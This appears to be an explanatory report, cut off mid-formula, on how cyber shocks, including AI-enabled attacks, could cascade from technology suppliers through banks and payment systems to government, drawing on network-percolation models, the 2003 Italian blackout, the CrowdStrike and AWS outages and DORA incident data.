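# Modeling how an AI-enabled cyberattack could cascade across financial and government systems

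## The systems involved and how a cyber shock can pass between them

A cyber shock is a loss of availability, integrity or confidentiality in digital systems that is large enough to disturb other organisations. It becomes a cascade when the first failures cause others, which cause more in turn. Since the 2010s, central banks, supervisors and academics have asked whether a failure in the computers of a bank or its supplier could cascade into a financial crisis or leave a government unable to pay pensions. In *Implications of Cyber Risk for Financial Stability*, a note for the US Federal Reserve, Brando, Kotidis and colleagues (2022) reported knowing of no incident that had significantly impaired the financial system. Research therefore relies largely on models, thought experiments and smaller incidents that spread but stopped short of a crisis.

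### Four layers

*Cyber Mapping the Financial System* (Brauchle, Göbel and colleagues, 2020), a paper by staff of Germany's central bank, provides a useful first map made of two networks. The financial network contains banks, insurers, funds and clearing houses. The cyber network contains the hardware, software, cloud services and communication lines they run on. The networks connect at certain points, such as where a bank uses a particular software product, and problems in the technology spread to finance through these connections. To follow a shock as far as government, it helps to split the financial network in two and add a government layer, which makes four layers in total.

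Technology suppliers sell the other layers computing, storage, software and network connections. *The future of financial stability and cyber risk* (Jason Healey et al., Brookings, 2018) notes that a few cloud providers hold a large and growing share of the world's computing. Companies also tend to run the same operating systems and applications. Two banks that have never lent to each other may therefore depend on the same supplier without knowing it. Suppliers themselves depend on electricity and telecoms, and on banks to pay their staff and collect invoices.

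Banks and market infrastructure make up the second layer. Banks hold deposits, lend, and send payments for their customers. Market infrastructure consists of the shared systems that support trading: exchanges, securities depositories, and central counterparties, which are clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller to protect each from the other's default. These systems have plenty of backup computers, but hardly any other institution could easily take over their functions. *Cyber Risk Scenarios, the Financial System, and Systemic Risk Assessment* (Kaffenberger and Kopp, 2019) makes this point about clearing platforms and about SWIFT, the network that carries payment messages between banks. International standards therefore call for market infrastructures to plan to resume critical systems within two hours of a disruption and complete settlement by the end of the day. Banks and market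 infrastructure depend on suppliers for nearly everything they do, and on the central bank for the final transfer of money.

That transfer happens in the third layer, the wholesale payment system, which banks use to send each other large payments. It is usually run by a central bank. Examples are Fedwire in the United States and CHAPS in Britain. Each bank keeps an account at the central bank, and a payment moves money from one account to another. Banks count on incoming payments to fund part of what they send, so the system depends on banks sending on time about as much as banks depend on the system staying up. *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), cites a 2023 technical fault at the Bank of England and a February 2025 outage of the euro area's TARGET services to show that operational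 problems in these systems can spread to core markets.

Government systems form the fourth layer. A treasury pays wages, pensions and benefits through the banks and the payment system, and collects taxes the same way. It borrows by selling bonds in the markets of the second layer. Banks, in turn, need proof of identity that usually goes back to a state record to open an account, and a land register to grant a mortgage. The early literature has little on this layer. Brauchle and colleagues' list of systemically important actors includes central banks and rating agencies, but no tax office or register. Kaffenberger and Kopp include one scenario, in which a country at war attacks its rival's government cloud providers, telecoms and energy distribution, disrupting payments, trading and clearing for several weeks as a side effect.

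At least one real attack has crossed three of these layers. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2022) uses confidential daily data to trace a multi-day attack on a technology supplier. The supplier's client banks had trouble sending payments over Fedwire, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time. Banks with no tie to the supplier then received less money than usual and risked running short of funds for their own payments.

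### Unavailable, corrupted, stolen

A cyber shock can damage any of the three properties in its definition. Availability means that authorised people can reach a system and use it on demand. Integrity means that data are accurate and complete. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can see the data. In 2020 attackers caused an availability shock at New Zealand's stock exchange by flooding its website with traffic, and the exchange halted trading for most of four days. In 2019 an intruder breached confidentiality at the American bank Capital One by accessing the data of more than 100 million customers, but the bank kept running.

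*Systemic cyber risk* (2020), a report by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, describes an accident that caused a data integrity problem. A European bank lost a storage system, switched to its backup site and found that the backups were not fully up to date. It stopped all operations until the records agreed again, which took just under two days.

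Corrupted data are the hardest of the three to recover from, because nobody knows which records to trust. After an outage the records are still right, so staff restart the system and work through the backlog. After a theft the stolen information cannot be made secret again, but the bank can open the next morning. After corruption the bank has to establish when the damage began, find a copy from before then, and re-enter everything that has happened since. The backups may be corrupted too, because automatic backups copy errors along with everything else. The bank also cannot fix its records alone, since they have to match those of its counterparties. Brando and colleagues note that a trade cannot become final while it is uncertain who holds the asset.

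In an extreme scenario developed by the ESRB, intruders spend months inside a large bank, compromise its backup and restoration processes, and then wipe the account balances. The bank activates its continuity plan, finds that it no longer works, and has to build new systems from scratch and recover the data partly by hand. The scenario is hypothetical, but the NotPetya malware of 2017 came close to it outside finance. The shipping company Maersk apparently recovered its data only because one server happened to be offline when the malware struck. The ESRB concluded that the destruction, encryption or alteration of data about value is the main cyber danger to financial stability. Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017) had already argued in *Toward a global norm against manipulating the integrity of financial data* that such manipulation carries a greater systemic risk than other forms of financial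 coercion.

### Common shock and contagion

Suppose forty guests fall ill after a wedding. They may all have eaten the same bad fish, or one guest may have arrived with a stomach virus that spread from table to table. The number of sick people is the same either way, but the remedy in the first case is to throw away the fish, and in the second it is to keep the sick away from the healthy.

A common shock is one event that hits many organisations at once because they share a component, without spreading from one to the next. Contagion is the spread of failure from one organisation to another along a link between them. Economists sometimes call these the popcorn effect and the domino effect. A single incident can involve both. In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in an update of SolarWinds' network management software, and about 18,000 organisations downloaded it, including banks and the US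 Treasury (Healey, Mosser and colleagues, 2021, *The ties that bind*). This common shock reached the financial system and government at the same time. The intruders seem to have wanted intelligence and left the banks running. If they had stopped the banks' payments, they would also have caused contagion of the kind Kotidis and Schreft observed.

Models of contagion need a few terms. A node is any single organisation or system in the network, such as a bank, a cloud provider or a land register. A dependency link is a link along which the failure of one node disables another. It has a direction: a small bank depends on its cloud provider, and the provider would barely notice the loss of the bank. The branching ratio is the average number of further failures that each failure causes. Take a flaw that disables 100 organisations at the start, and let the ratio be 0.8 in one case and 1.2 in the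 other:

Ratio 0.8: 100 + 80 + 64 + 51 + 41 + … = 500

Ratio 1.2: 100 + 120 + 144 + 173 + 207 + … = no limit

With 0.8, the tenth round of spread adds about 11 failures, and the total eventually levels off at 500. With 1.2, the tenth round adds about 619, bringing the total to more than 3,200.

For any ratio R below 1, the final total is the starting number divided by (1 − R). A cascade that dies out can still do a lot of damage. At a ratio of 0.95, for example, the 100 failures become 2,000. The formula combines the two mechanisms, since the common shock sets the starting number and contagion sets the ratio.

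A ratio above 1 makes growth possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the ratio is an average and a chain that begins with a single failure can stop by chance. If the number of further failures each failure causes varies as independent random events do (a Poisson distribution), with a mean of 1.2, about 69 in 100 such chains die out. A chain that begins with 100 failures almost never does. Growth eventually stops because the network runs out of nodes that can still fail and because people disconnect and repair things. Real networks are also unevenly connected. A clearing house has far more dependants than a village bank, so the average is a poor guide to what follows when a particular node fails.

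### Solvent and unable to pay

A bank fails financially when its debts exceed its assets, or when it runs out of cash and nobody will lend to it. It fails operationally when it has money but cannot move it. The clearest example of operational failure happened forty years ago and did not involve an attacker.

In 1985 the Bank of New York was one of four institutions that cleared most trades in US government bonds for the large Wall Street brokers. *Discount Window Lending* (Ennis and Price, 2015) describes how the Federal Reserve's system automatically took the price of the bonds out of the bank's account each time a seller delivered them. Normally the bank soon passed the bonds on to the buyers and got its money back. But the bank had recently installed software that failed once it had to process 32,000 transactions, and the fault damaged the database recording where each bond should go.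 On 21 November bonds kept coming in and the bank could not send them on. Its overdraft passed $20 billion by 2:15 p.m. and came close to $30 billion by 8:30 p.m.

The New York Fed lent the bank $22.6 billion overnight, one and a half times the bank's total assets and the largest such loan up to then. Customers' bonds and the bank's own assets fully secured the loan, and the bank repaid it the next day, once its computers worked again. But the failure had already affected other firms, which became less willing and less able to pass securities among themselves when the New York Fed stopped accepting transfers for the bank's account for about an hour and a half that morning. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank 'Glitch'* (1985) reports that the failure threatened to disrupt the financing of the federal deficit, because the government borrows in this same market.

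More capital would not have repaired that database. Capital and liquidity, the standard defences against financial crises, pay for a response and absorb losses, but Brando and colleagues doubt that they do much to speed up the recovery of systems or data.

An operational failure that lasts long enough turns into a financial one. In a harsher variant of the ESRB's scenario, the intruders also disable the systems the affected bank uses to manage its collateral. The bank then cannot meet a clearing house's demands for collateral, which would probably trigger default procedures against a bank that may have been sound a week earlier. Emergency loans from the central bank could cover the shortfall, provided that the central bank believes the bank is solvent and the disruption is temporary. In 1985 the Fed could count the collateral for its loan, but a central bank might not be able to do so if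 the records of who owns what were corrupted.

### The early frameworks

The Brookings paper is among the first attempts to connect cyber risk with the theory of financial crises. Healey and his co-authors began with three channels that the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research had proposed: the lack of substitutes for key financial hubs, loss of public confidence, and loss of data integrity. They added a fourth, the lack of substitutes for shared technology. They also sorted the crises an adversary might cause into three types. A slow-burn crisis is prolonged disruption that stays below the level that would provoke a military response. In an exacerbated crisis, the attacker worsens trouble already in the system, as someone might have done in 2008 by jamming central banks' communications during a rescue. An initiated crisis is one that would not have happened without the attack.

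Kaffenberger and Kopp described how a cyber shock at one institution can spread to others. The institution's lenders lose confidence and stop funding it. It misses payments, and institutions that were counting on the money run short. To raise cash, they are forced to sell assets in a fire sale, which lowers the price and causes losses for everyone else who holds the same assets. The losses reduce firms' capital until some are insolvent. After the initial cyber shock, this is an ordinary financial crisis, and economists know each link from earlier ones. The trigger is new, and so is the reliance of so many firms on the same few systems.

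The ESRB's model is less linear. It has four stages (context, shock, amplification, systemic event), and during amplification, operational trouble, financial loss and fading confidence can worsen one another in any order. A shock becomes systemic when the damage exceeds what the system can absorb. The ESRB did not quantify that threshold or estimate how long its scenarios would take to unfold. Like the other early frameworks, its model shows which way a shock could travel but does not estimate how often it would get from one step to the next.

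Some economists doubt that a cyber shock would spread far. Brauchle and colleagues cite Danielsson, Fouché and Macrae, who argue that almost all cyber risk is a matter for individual firms, and that an attack would have to coincide with some other, non-cyber trouble to become systemic. Healey and colleagues partly agree, saying that even a massive disruption may not cause a crisis when markets are stable. But an attacker who is already inside a system can wait until markets are unstable. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) therefore object to treating cyber risk like severe weather, because a strategic attacker chooses both the target and the moment. Newer theory has begun to account for that choice. *Cybersecurity and financial stability* (Anand, Duley and Gai, 2026), for example, models security spending as a contest between banks and attackers.

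Adrian and colleagues see the main danger of AI in scale, more than in any new type of attack, because attackers can find and use the same weakness at many institutions within a short time. That raises the starting number in the arithmetic above, and may also raise the ratio if systems fail faster than they can be repaired. It is still necessary to ask how far such a shock would spread from a supplier through banks and payments to government services, and whether models built for accidents, in which failures strike at random and no attacker is watching the response, can be relied on at all for an AI-enabled attack.

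## How failure spreads between two networks that depend on each other

A branching ratio measures how fast failures multiply but not where they happen. When two networks depend on each other, a failure in one can disable part of the other, which can then disable more of the first. The best-known model of this loop comes from physics. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010) coupled two random networks and calculated how much random damage the pair can absorb. Slightly more damage than that makes both networks collapse completely. Their main example was a power grid and the communication network that controls it, but engineers dispute whether the model fits even that case.

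### A single network

Percolation theory describes how much of a network stays connected as nodes or links disappear. In a large network whose links join nodes at random, if the average number of links per node, k, is high enough, most nodes belong to one connected cluster, called the giant component. The rest are in small fragments.

A node is outside the giant component only if none of its links leads into it. Let S be the share of all nodes that are inside. The average node then has kS links into the component, and because links fall at random, the chance of having none is exp(−kS). So:

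S = 1 − exp(−kS)

Now remove nodes at random until only a share p of them remains. To be in the giant component, a node has to survive the removal and also have a link into the component:

S = p(1 − exp(−kS))

When S is small, the right-hand side is close to pkS, so a giant component can exist only if pk is above 1, which puts the threshold at p = 1/k. The product pk is the average number of surviving neighbours per node. It works much like a branching ratio, but for the spread of connection.

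With k = 4, the giant component shrinks gradually as the network loses nodes. It holds 98% of the original nodes when none are missing, 53% when 60% remain, and 9% when 30% remain, and it disappears at 25%.

### Two networks

Buldyrev and his co-authors added a second network, B, with as many nodes as the first, A, and random links of its own. Each node in A depends on one randomly chosen node in B, which depends on it in return. A power station needs a communication node to control it, for example, and the communication node needs the station's electricity. A node works only if its partner works and it belongs to the giant component of its own network. The cascade then runs as follows:

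1. Remove a random share of the nodes in A.
2. Drop every A node that has lost its connection to A's giant component.
3. Remove the partners in B of all the A nodes lost so far.
4. Drop every B node that has lost its connection to B's giant component, and remove its partner in A.
5. Go back to step 2, and repeat until nothing changes.

The cascade continues because the two networks have different links. Nodes that are connected in A may be split into separate groups in B, and removing those groups breaks A apart in new places.

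If both networks have k links per node, the share P of nodes still working at the end satisfies:

P = p(1 − exp(−kP))²

The bracket is the chance that a node has a link into the working component. It is squared because the node needs such a link in its own network and its partner needs one in the other. Because of the square, the right-hand side is close to pk²P² when P is small. This is far smaller than P, so a small working component cannot hold together. The smallest component that can hold together has size 1.2564/k, and a working component exists only if p is at least 2.4554/k.

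For k = 4, the coupled pair collapses when fewer than about 61% of the nodes in A remain. Just above that threshold about 31% of the nodes still work, and just below it none do. Removing 38% of A leaves 37% of the nodes working, and removing 40% leaves nothing. With 40% removed, the percentage still working after each round is:

60 → 53 → 43 → 39 → 36 → 34 → 33 → 31 → 30 → 28 → 27 → 25 → 22 → 18 → 11 → 0

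*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks*, a 2010 review by Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, describes simulations of a cascade between two networks of 128,000 nodes each. By the eighth round the cascade seemed to be dying out, with a loss of only about 1.4 percentage points per round, but seven rounds later nothing worked. A slowdown in this kind of system is therefore poor evidence that the worst is over.

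More networks make the system more fragile. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Recent progress on cascading failures and recovery in interdependent networks*, give the equation for n networks that depend on one another node for node, without closed loops among the networks. The exponent 2 becomes n. With k = 4 in every network, the thresholds are:

| Number of networks | Collapse when fewer than this share remains | Share working just before collapse |
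|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | declines gradually to 0 |
| 2 | 61% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 48% |
| 4 | 88% | 58% |

Suppliers, banks, payment systems and governments also form four layers, but they depend on each other far less than this. For example, a tax office does not shut down because one particular bank has.

### Why hubs stop helping

Many real networks have a few hubs with very many links and many nodes with only one or two. On its own, such a network is very robust against random failure. Where links are most unequally distributed, a giant component remains even after almost all nodes fail at random, because enough hubs survive to connect the remaining nodes.

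Coupling reverses this. In simulations with an average of four links per node, Buldyrev and his co-authors found that the more unevenly links were spread among nodes, the less random damage the pair of networks could take. In a 2009 preprint of the work, they explain that because the pairing is random, a hub in one network usually depends on a poorly connected node in the other. That node is easily cut off, and the hub then fails too. For the same average number of links, a network with hubs also has more poorly connected nodes, so more nodes in the other network depend on weak partners.

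This result depends on the random pairing. Li and colleagues review work showing that the pair tolerates more random failure when hubs depend on hubs, and that two networks with identical links behave like a single network. Large banks tend to use large suppliers, so assuming random pairing probably exaggerates this weakness in finance. However, matching hubs with hubs makes the pair more vulnerable to an attacker who deliberately removes the hubs.

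### Partial dependence, spare suppliers and backups

In most real systems that depend on each other, only some nodes rely on the other network. Some servers have their own generators, and some banks run their own data centres. Havlin and colleagues describe a version of the model in which only a share q of the nodes in each network depends on the other. In their simulations, the networks collapse suddenly when q is 0.8 and gradually when q is 0.1.

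Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Eradicating catastrophic collapse in interdependent networks via reinforced nodes*, give a formula for the lowest q at which a sudden collapse is possible, if the same random share of nodes fails in both networks:

q₀ = (1 + k − √(2k + 1)) / k

For k = 4 this is exactly 0.5, so the sudden collapse disappears if at least half the nodes in each network can function without the other network. Better-connected networks can tolerate more dependence, up to about 0.67 at k = 12.

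A node may also have several supporters and need only one of them. *Cascade of failures in coupled network systems with multiple support-dependent relations* (Shao, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2010) models this case. Each node has a random number of support links and works as long as one of its supporters does. With an average of four links per node in both networks, network A can lose up to 57% of its nodes before the collapse. The limit is 39% when each node has a single partner, and 75% for a network that depends on nothing. The collapse is still sudden, with 20% of the nodes in A and 46% of those in B working just before it. As the average number of support links grows without limit, each network behaves more and more like one that depends on nothing.

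Yuan and colleagues also studied nodes with backup resources, such as a neighbourhood with its own generator. Such a node and the cluster around it keep working after losing contact with the giant component. For two fully dependent random networks, backing up about 17.6% of the nodes, picked at random, prevents the sudden collapse, whatever the value of k. The share needed falls quickly as dependence weakens, and their formula gives about 7% at k = 4 and q = 0.8. When they coupled the US power grid to an artificial network with hubs and set q to 0.65, about 2% was enough. However, the share needed rises with the number of networks, to about 47% for four that depend on one another completely.

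These remedies are cheap if they work as assumed, but a collapse can still be large even if they make it gradual instead of sudden. The calculations also assume that suppliers and backups fail independently. Four suppliers that run the same faulty software can all fail together, so they give no more protection against that fault than one would. Similarly, a backup that has copied corrupted records cannot keep a system running.

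### When connections help

In these models, a connection between the networks can only do harm, because it transmits nothing but failure. In real infrastructure, people build connections for their benefits. Neighbouring power grids, for instance, share spare capacity.

Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled load as grains of sand landing on random nodes. A node that gets more grains than it can hold topples and sheds them to its neighbours, which may topple in turn. A few grains vanish along the way, so the load does not grow forever. The researchers joined two such networks, with three links per node inside each, and varied the share of nodes that also had a link to the other network. Raising that share from 0.05% to 7.5% reduced by 70% the chance that a cascade would topple more than half of a network, because the other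 network absorbed the excess.

Beyond that point, more links made large cascades more likely again. Cascades from the neighbouring network could cross over more easily, and each new link let the system hold more load, which fed bigger cascades. Connecting two networks to protect each of them can therefore expose the combined system to larger failures. The best number of links may also differ between the two networks. If one starts cascades more often than the other, only one can have the number that suits it.

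### Topology against physics

Failures also spread differently in a power grid than in a percolation model. When a line fails, its current shifts to other lines, and the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared the sizes of blackouts from a power model with two measures based only on the pattern of links. They concluded that judging a grid by that pattern alone can be misleading.

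Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014) tested the coupled model in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*. They used data on the Polish grid, which has 2,383 nodes, and paired it with a communication network that had nearly the same layout. They removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share of grid nodes with a communication partner. In the Buldyrev model, more coupling always made the pair weaker.

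Korkali and his co-authors ran the same test on three models that calculate power flows and let a control centre use the communication network to relieve overloaded lines. In one, communication nodes have batteries and never lose power. In another, they fail in proportion to the local loss of electricity. Coupling made the grid more robust in both, because the control centre could stop cascades from spreading. Coupling did harm only in the third model, where generators and customers disconnect as soon as their communication node fails. Korkali and his co-authors regard that design as unrealistic, because engineers try to avoid it.

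The simple models ranked network layouts in nearly the same order as a power-flow model did, with grid-like lattices the weakest and networks with hubs the strongest. They were also not always too pessimistic, since the Polish grid without any coupling was much more fragile in the power-flow model than in a simple contagion model.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review that covers the percolation models, accepts that coupling makes a grid more robust if a power station keeps running after its control unit fails, and less robust if the station fails too. The remaining disagreement is about whether a node stops when it loses its partner or keeps running without the partner's help, which can be checked for each link.

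### What happened in Italy

Buldyrev and his co-authors presented the blackout of 28 September 2003, which cut power to nearly all of Italy, as a real case of their loop. By their account, the shutdown of power stations disabled nodes of the Internet communication network, and this shut down more power stations. They illustrated the cascade on a map that used the real locations of the Italian networks but assumed that each server was connected to the nearest power station. Havlin and colleagues later captioned the same picture a "cartoon of a typical cascade".

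The official investigation for UCTE, the association of continental Europe's grid operators, gives a different account. According to its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), the trouble began at 03:01, when current jumped from a heavily loaded Swiss power line to a tree and the line shut off. A neighbouring line took over much of the load and ran at about 110% of its capacity, which it could sustain for roughly 15 minutes. Ten minutes after the first failure, the Swiss coordination centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to import 300 megawatts less. Italy did so within another ten minutes, but the reduction was not enough. At 03:25 the second line also hit a tree.

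Within about 12 seconds, the remaining lines into Italy shut off, leaving the country some 6,600 megawatts short. Automatic systems disconnected pumps and customers to restore the balance, but power stations were shutting down as well. The grid collapsed two and a half minutes after the separation. UCTE's list of reasons the large generating units stopped includes low frequency, overheated exhaust gases and boiler failure, but not loss of communications.

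*The Italian 2003 blackout* (Berizzi, 2004) likewise attributes the collapse to the sudden loss of imports and the failure to disconnect enough demand. The Italian and French energy regulators, in their *Report on the Events of September 28th, 2003* (AEEG and CRE, 2004), put most of the blame for the separation on the Swiss operators. The telephones worked that night, but the regulators found that the operators had warned their neighbours too late and asked for too little.

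Communication networks did fail later, during the recovery. From 06:31 to 13:17 the control centre in Rome received no data from the areas around Florence and northern Rome, because a telecom company's network was down. UCTE judged that this had little effect on the length of the recovery. But from 08:50 the outage also covered Naples and Palermo, which made the work harder to coordinate. Problems with remote control also forced staff to travel to substations in the south and operate switches on site. The three-hour delay between the blackout and the first telecom outage would fit backup batteries running out, though this is an inference.

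Communication failures slowed the return of power in parts of Italy, but the record contains no sign that they helped bring down the grid, which is the claim that made the blackout famous. An earlier incident also suggests that connections alone don't explain the collapse. In May 1993 most of the Italian grid separated from the rest of Europe in a similar way, with a shortfall of 4,100 megawatts, and it survived. UCTE attributes the difference to the electrical instability that came with the 2003 separation, and a model of connections leaves that instability out.

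### From power grids to banks

Havlin and colleagues extend the idea to finance, describing banks, insurers and other firms as networks that depend on one another. They say these connections played a major part in the financial crisis of the time, but they do not model them. The central rule of the percolation model, that a node stops working when it leaves the giant component, has no counterpart in banking. If every other bank stopped lending to a bank, it would still have its deposits, its loans and its account at the central bank, through which it could pay any other member of the wholesale payment system.

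Percolation also doesn't suit that system's structure. Every bank connects to the same operator, so losing some banks doesn't gradually disconnect the others. The surviving banks can still pay each other as long as the operator is running, but not if it is down.

A bank usually closes because it is short of capital or cash, which models of financial clearing include and the percolation model does not. The rounds of the percolation cascade also don't represent any length of time, yet a bank may get through a two-hour outage with little harm and be in serious trouble after two days. Thresholds such as 61% of nodes remaining, or 17.6% with backups, therefore can't be used to estimate how many bank closures a country could withstand.

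The dependency link carries over to banks and their computing suppliers. A bank that runs its accounts on a supplier's computers stops operating when those computers stop, unless it can run the accounts elsewhere. Failure spreads much more slowly from banks to a supplier, which can usually keep its machines on for days or weeks without its banks, so in the first days of a shock it spreads mostly from suppliers to banks.

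When dependence runs only one way, the collapse is no longer sudden. Suppose B depends on A node for node, but A does not depend on B, and both have four links per node. In the percolation equations, B then shrinks gradually as A loses nodes, and loses its giant component only when fewer than about 40% of A's nodes remain. With dependence in both directions, the threshold was 61%. A failed supplier can still take down many banks, but mostly through the direct loss of its service rather than the back-and-forth failures that drive the Buldyrev cascade.

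A fast loop is more plausible among the banks, because each relies on incoming payments to fund the payments it makes that day. The load models are the closer analogy, because a bank with spare cash can absorb a missing payment, as a neighbouring grid absorbs excess load, and passes the shortage on only when its reserves run low.

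## One flaw in shared technology striking many institutions at once

Suppose 300 banks that have no dealings with one another run the same program, and an update to it contains an error. Each bank stops operating when it installs the update. No bank's failure causes another's, so the branching ratio is zero, and cutting every link between the banks would not have prevented any of the failures.

Institutions may share a place or a product. Banks that rent computers from the same cloud provider may depend on machines in the same buildings, and they stop when those machines stop. Banks that install the same security program run separate copies on their own computers, perhaps on different continents, but a flaw in the program still reaches them all. A large accident of each kind happened during 2024 and 2025.

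### CrowdStrike and Amazon

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon software, which monitors computers for intrusions. Windows machines that installed it crashed and could not restart properly. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to large organisations. Staff had to repair many machines by hand, and it took six days to get about 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations back online.

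The disruption to finance was fairly minor. The London Stock Exchange's news service, which publishes company announcements, was down for part of the day, but shares kept trading. Customers of Capitec, a large South African bank, had trouble paying by card for some hours. Public services and transport were hit harder. US Social Security offices closed to the public for the day, emergency call centres in several American states had outages, and many doctors' surgeries in England lost access to their appointment and records system. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

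The second accident began in Amazon Web Services' data centres in northern Virginia on 20 October 2025. According to Amazon, a fault in the system that automatically manages internet addresses left the address record of one of its databases empty, so other programs could not find the database. The failure cascaded through other Amazon services that relied on the database and reached Amazon's customers as a common shock. Engineers fixed the address record in about three hours, but full recovery took about 15 hours.

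In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland had trouble reaching their accounts, and the website of the tax authority, HMRC, also had problems. In the United States, the outage hit the payment app Venmo and the trading platforms Robinhood and Coinbase. Most of these services came back the same day.

Neither accident became a financial crisis, probably because the wholesale payment systems and the main clearing houses kept running, so banks could still settle with one another. Other likely reasons are that the records stayed accurate, markets were calm, and the suppliers found the cause within hours with no attacker working against them. The accidents therefore show how widely a flaw in shared technology can reach, but they provide little evidence about an outage that lasts a week or corrupts data.

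### What the European records add

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to report every major technology failure. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, published the first year's results in their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Firms reported 3,383 major incidents, and 29% of them began with a failure at a third party, such as a technology supplier, another financial firm or an infrastructure operator. Attacks and other security breaches accounted for only 10%.

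Two of the largest events were common shocks. The TARGET outage of 27 February 2025 began when a storage component failed. It stopped the euro area's wholesale payment system for about 10 hours and securities settlement for about 8, and some people received their salaries and pensions late. On 28 April a blackout cut power to Spain and Portugal for about 10 hours. The major banks' and insurers' data centres ran on generators throughout, but many customers could not pay because they had no internet connection or the card terminals had stopped working.

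The authorities explain spikes in the monthly reports for February, April and May but mention none for October, when the Amazon outage occurred. This suggests the outage did limited damage to finance in the EU, although the count leaves out about 15% of the year's incidents, for which firms had not filed a final report by early February 2026.

Fewer than 18% of the incidents affected other financial firms, and almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients or none. The authorities take this as a sign that firms generally contained the damage. But each firm files its own report, and small banks often share one provider, so a single failure can produce dozens of reports. A supplier outage that cuts off 900 clients at each of 50 banks would appear as 50 minor incidents, even though 45,000 clients lost service.

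### Why adding members does not dilute the risk

An insurer that covers many houses in different towns can predict its yearly losses quite well, because the fires are separate and average out. A shared flaw does not average out. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove this for expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst given share of cases. If every member of a group depends on the same component, the expected shortfall per member cannot fall below about:

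M × min(1, p / (1 − τ))

- M is the loss each member suffers when the shared component fails.
- p is the probability of that failure in a given period, such as a year.
- τ (tau) sets how extreme the cases are. With τ = 99%, expected shortfall is the average over the worst 1% of cases.
- "min" means the smaller of the two numbers in the brackets.

If p is 0.5% and τ is 99%, the component fails in 0.5% of all cases, and these make up half of the worst 1%. The average loss in the worst 1% is therefore at least half of M, whether there are 10 members or 10,000. If p is 1% or more, the component fails in all of the worst 1% of cases, and the floor is M. The members' ordinary, unrelated losses add to this floor. Nagaraj and Lee prove the case where p is at most 1 − τ, and the floor's cap at M follows from the definition of expected shortfall.

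The two columns below compare members that share one flaw with members that each have a separate flaw. Every member has a 0.5% chance of losing M in both columns, so the average loss over all cases is the same.

| Number of members | Expected shortfall per member, separate flaws | Expected shortfall per member, one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% of M | 50% of M |
| 100 | 3% of M | 50% of M |
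| 10,000 | 0.7% of M | 50% of M |

Nagaraj and Lee also checked their formula by simulating groups of up to 2,048 members, with p = 3%, τ = 95% and an ordinary loss of 0.15 M per member. The formula gives 0.75 M, and the simulation settled at 0.752 M. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real institutions, because all the numbers are illustrative.

Their members are AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, rather than banks. The agents are all built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system that many products use, and the common shock is something like a faulty update to that model. Applying the result to banks that share a supplier is an analogy. The mathematics still applies because it needs only a shared event and a loss for each member, but real banks differ in how much they would lose. Some have a second supplier, and some can work by hand for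 a day. If only some members depend on the component, the floor shrinks in proportion to their share.

Using more suppliers helps less than one might expect. If the members are divided equally between two suppliers, each with an independent 0.5% chance of failing, a failure does half the damage but happens about twice as often. These failures all still fall within the worst 1% of cases, so the expected shortfall stays at half of M. In the worst 0.1% of cases, however, the average loss drops from M with one supplier to about 0.51 M with two. With ten suppliers, the figure for the worst 1% also drops, to 11% of M.

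The formula probably still undervalues a second supplier. It treats losing half the banks as exactly half as bad as losing all of them, but customers can often turn to the banks that still work.

The hardest number to estimate is p. Nagaraj and Lee concede that the record may contain one such event or none. Twenty years without one would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a p anywhere from zero to about 14% a year. With τ at 99%, the floor could then be anywhere from zero to M. They also point out that investigators cannot tell from total losses alone whether a common shock or contagion caused them, and so have to trace how each firm failed.

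### Who the shared suppliers are

DORA also requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. According to Banco de España, Spain's central bank, authorities collected these registers in April and May 2025. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) announced the resulting list of 19 suppliers on 18 November. The EU agencies will oversee these suppliers directly and are to review the list every year.

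According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), the EU's criteria for designating a technology supplier as critical include the damage a large failure at the supplier would cause and the importance of the firms that rely on it. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the 19 designated suppliers, alongside data centre operators, telecom companies and specialist financial technology firms.

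At the end of 2023, more than 30% of the outsourcing budgets of the EU's significant banks went to 10 providers, most of them headquartered outside the EU. Mitratech's *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk* cites this finding from the European Central Bank's analysis of earlier registers.

Spending is a rough guide to dependence, since the failure of a cheap product can stop an expensive one from working. CrowdStrike is not on the list of 19, although its update caused one of the largest outages on record. Free open-source software usually comes without a supply contract, so a register of contracts is a poor way to count the banks that use a particular piece of it.

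### An index for the United States

Baker and Lee (2026), in *Systemic Cyber Risk*, a staff report of the New York Fed, try to measure the vulnerability of the whole US financial system. They combine data on roughly 5,000 financial institutions and their suppliers into a quarterly index:

Index = A × (T₁F₁ + T₂F₂ + T₃F₃ + …)

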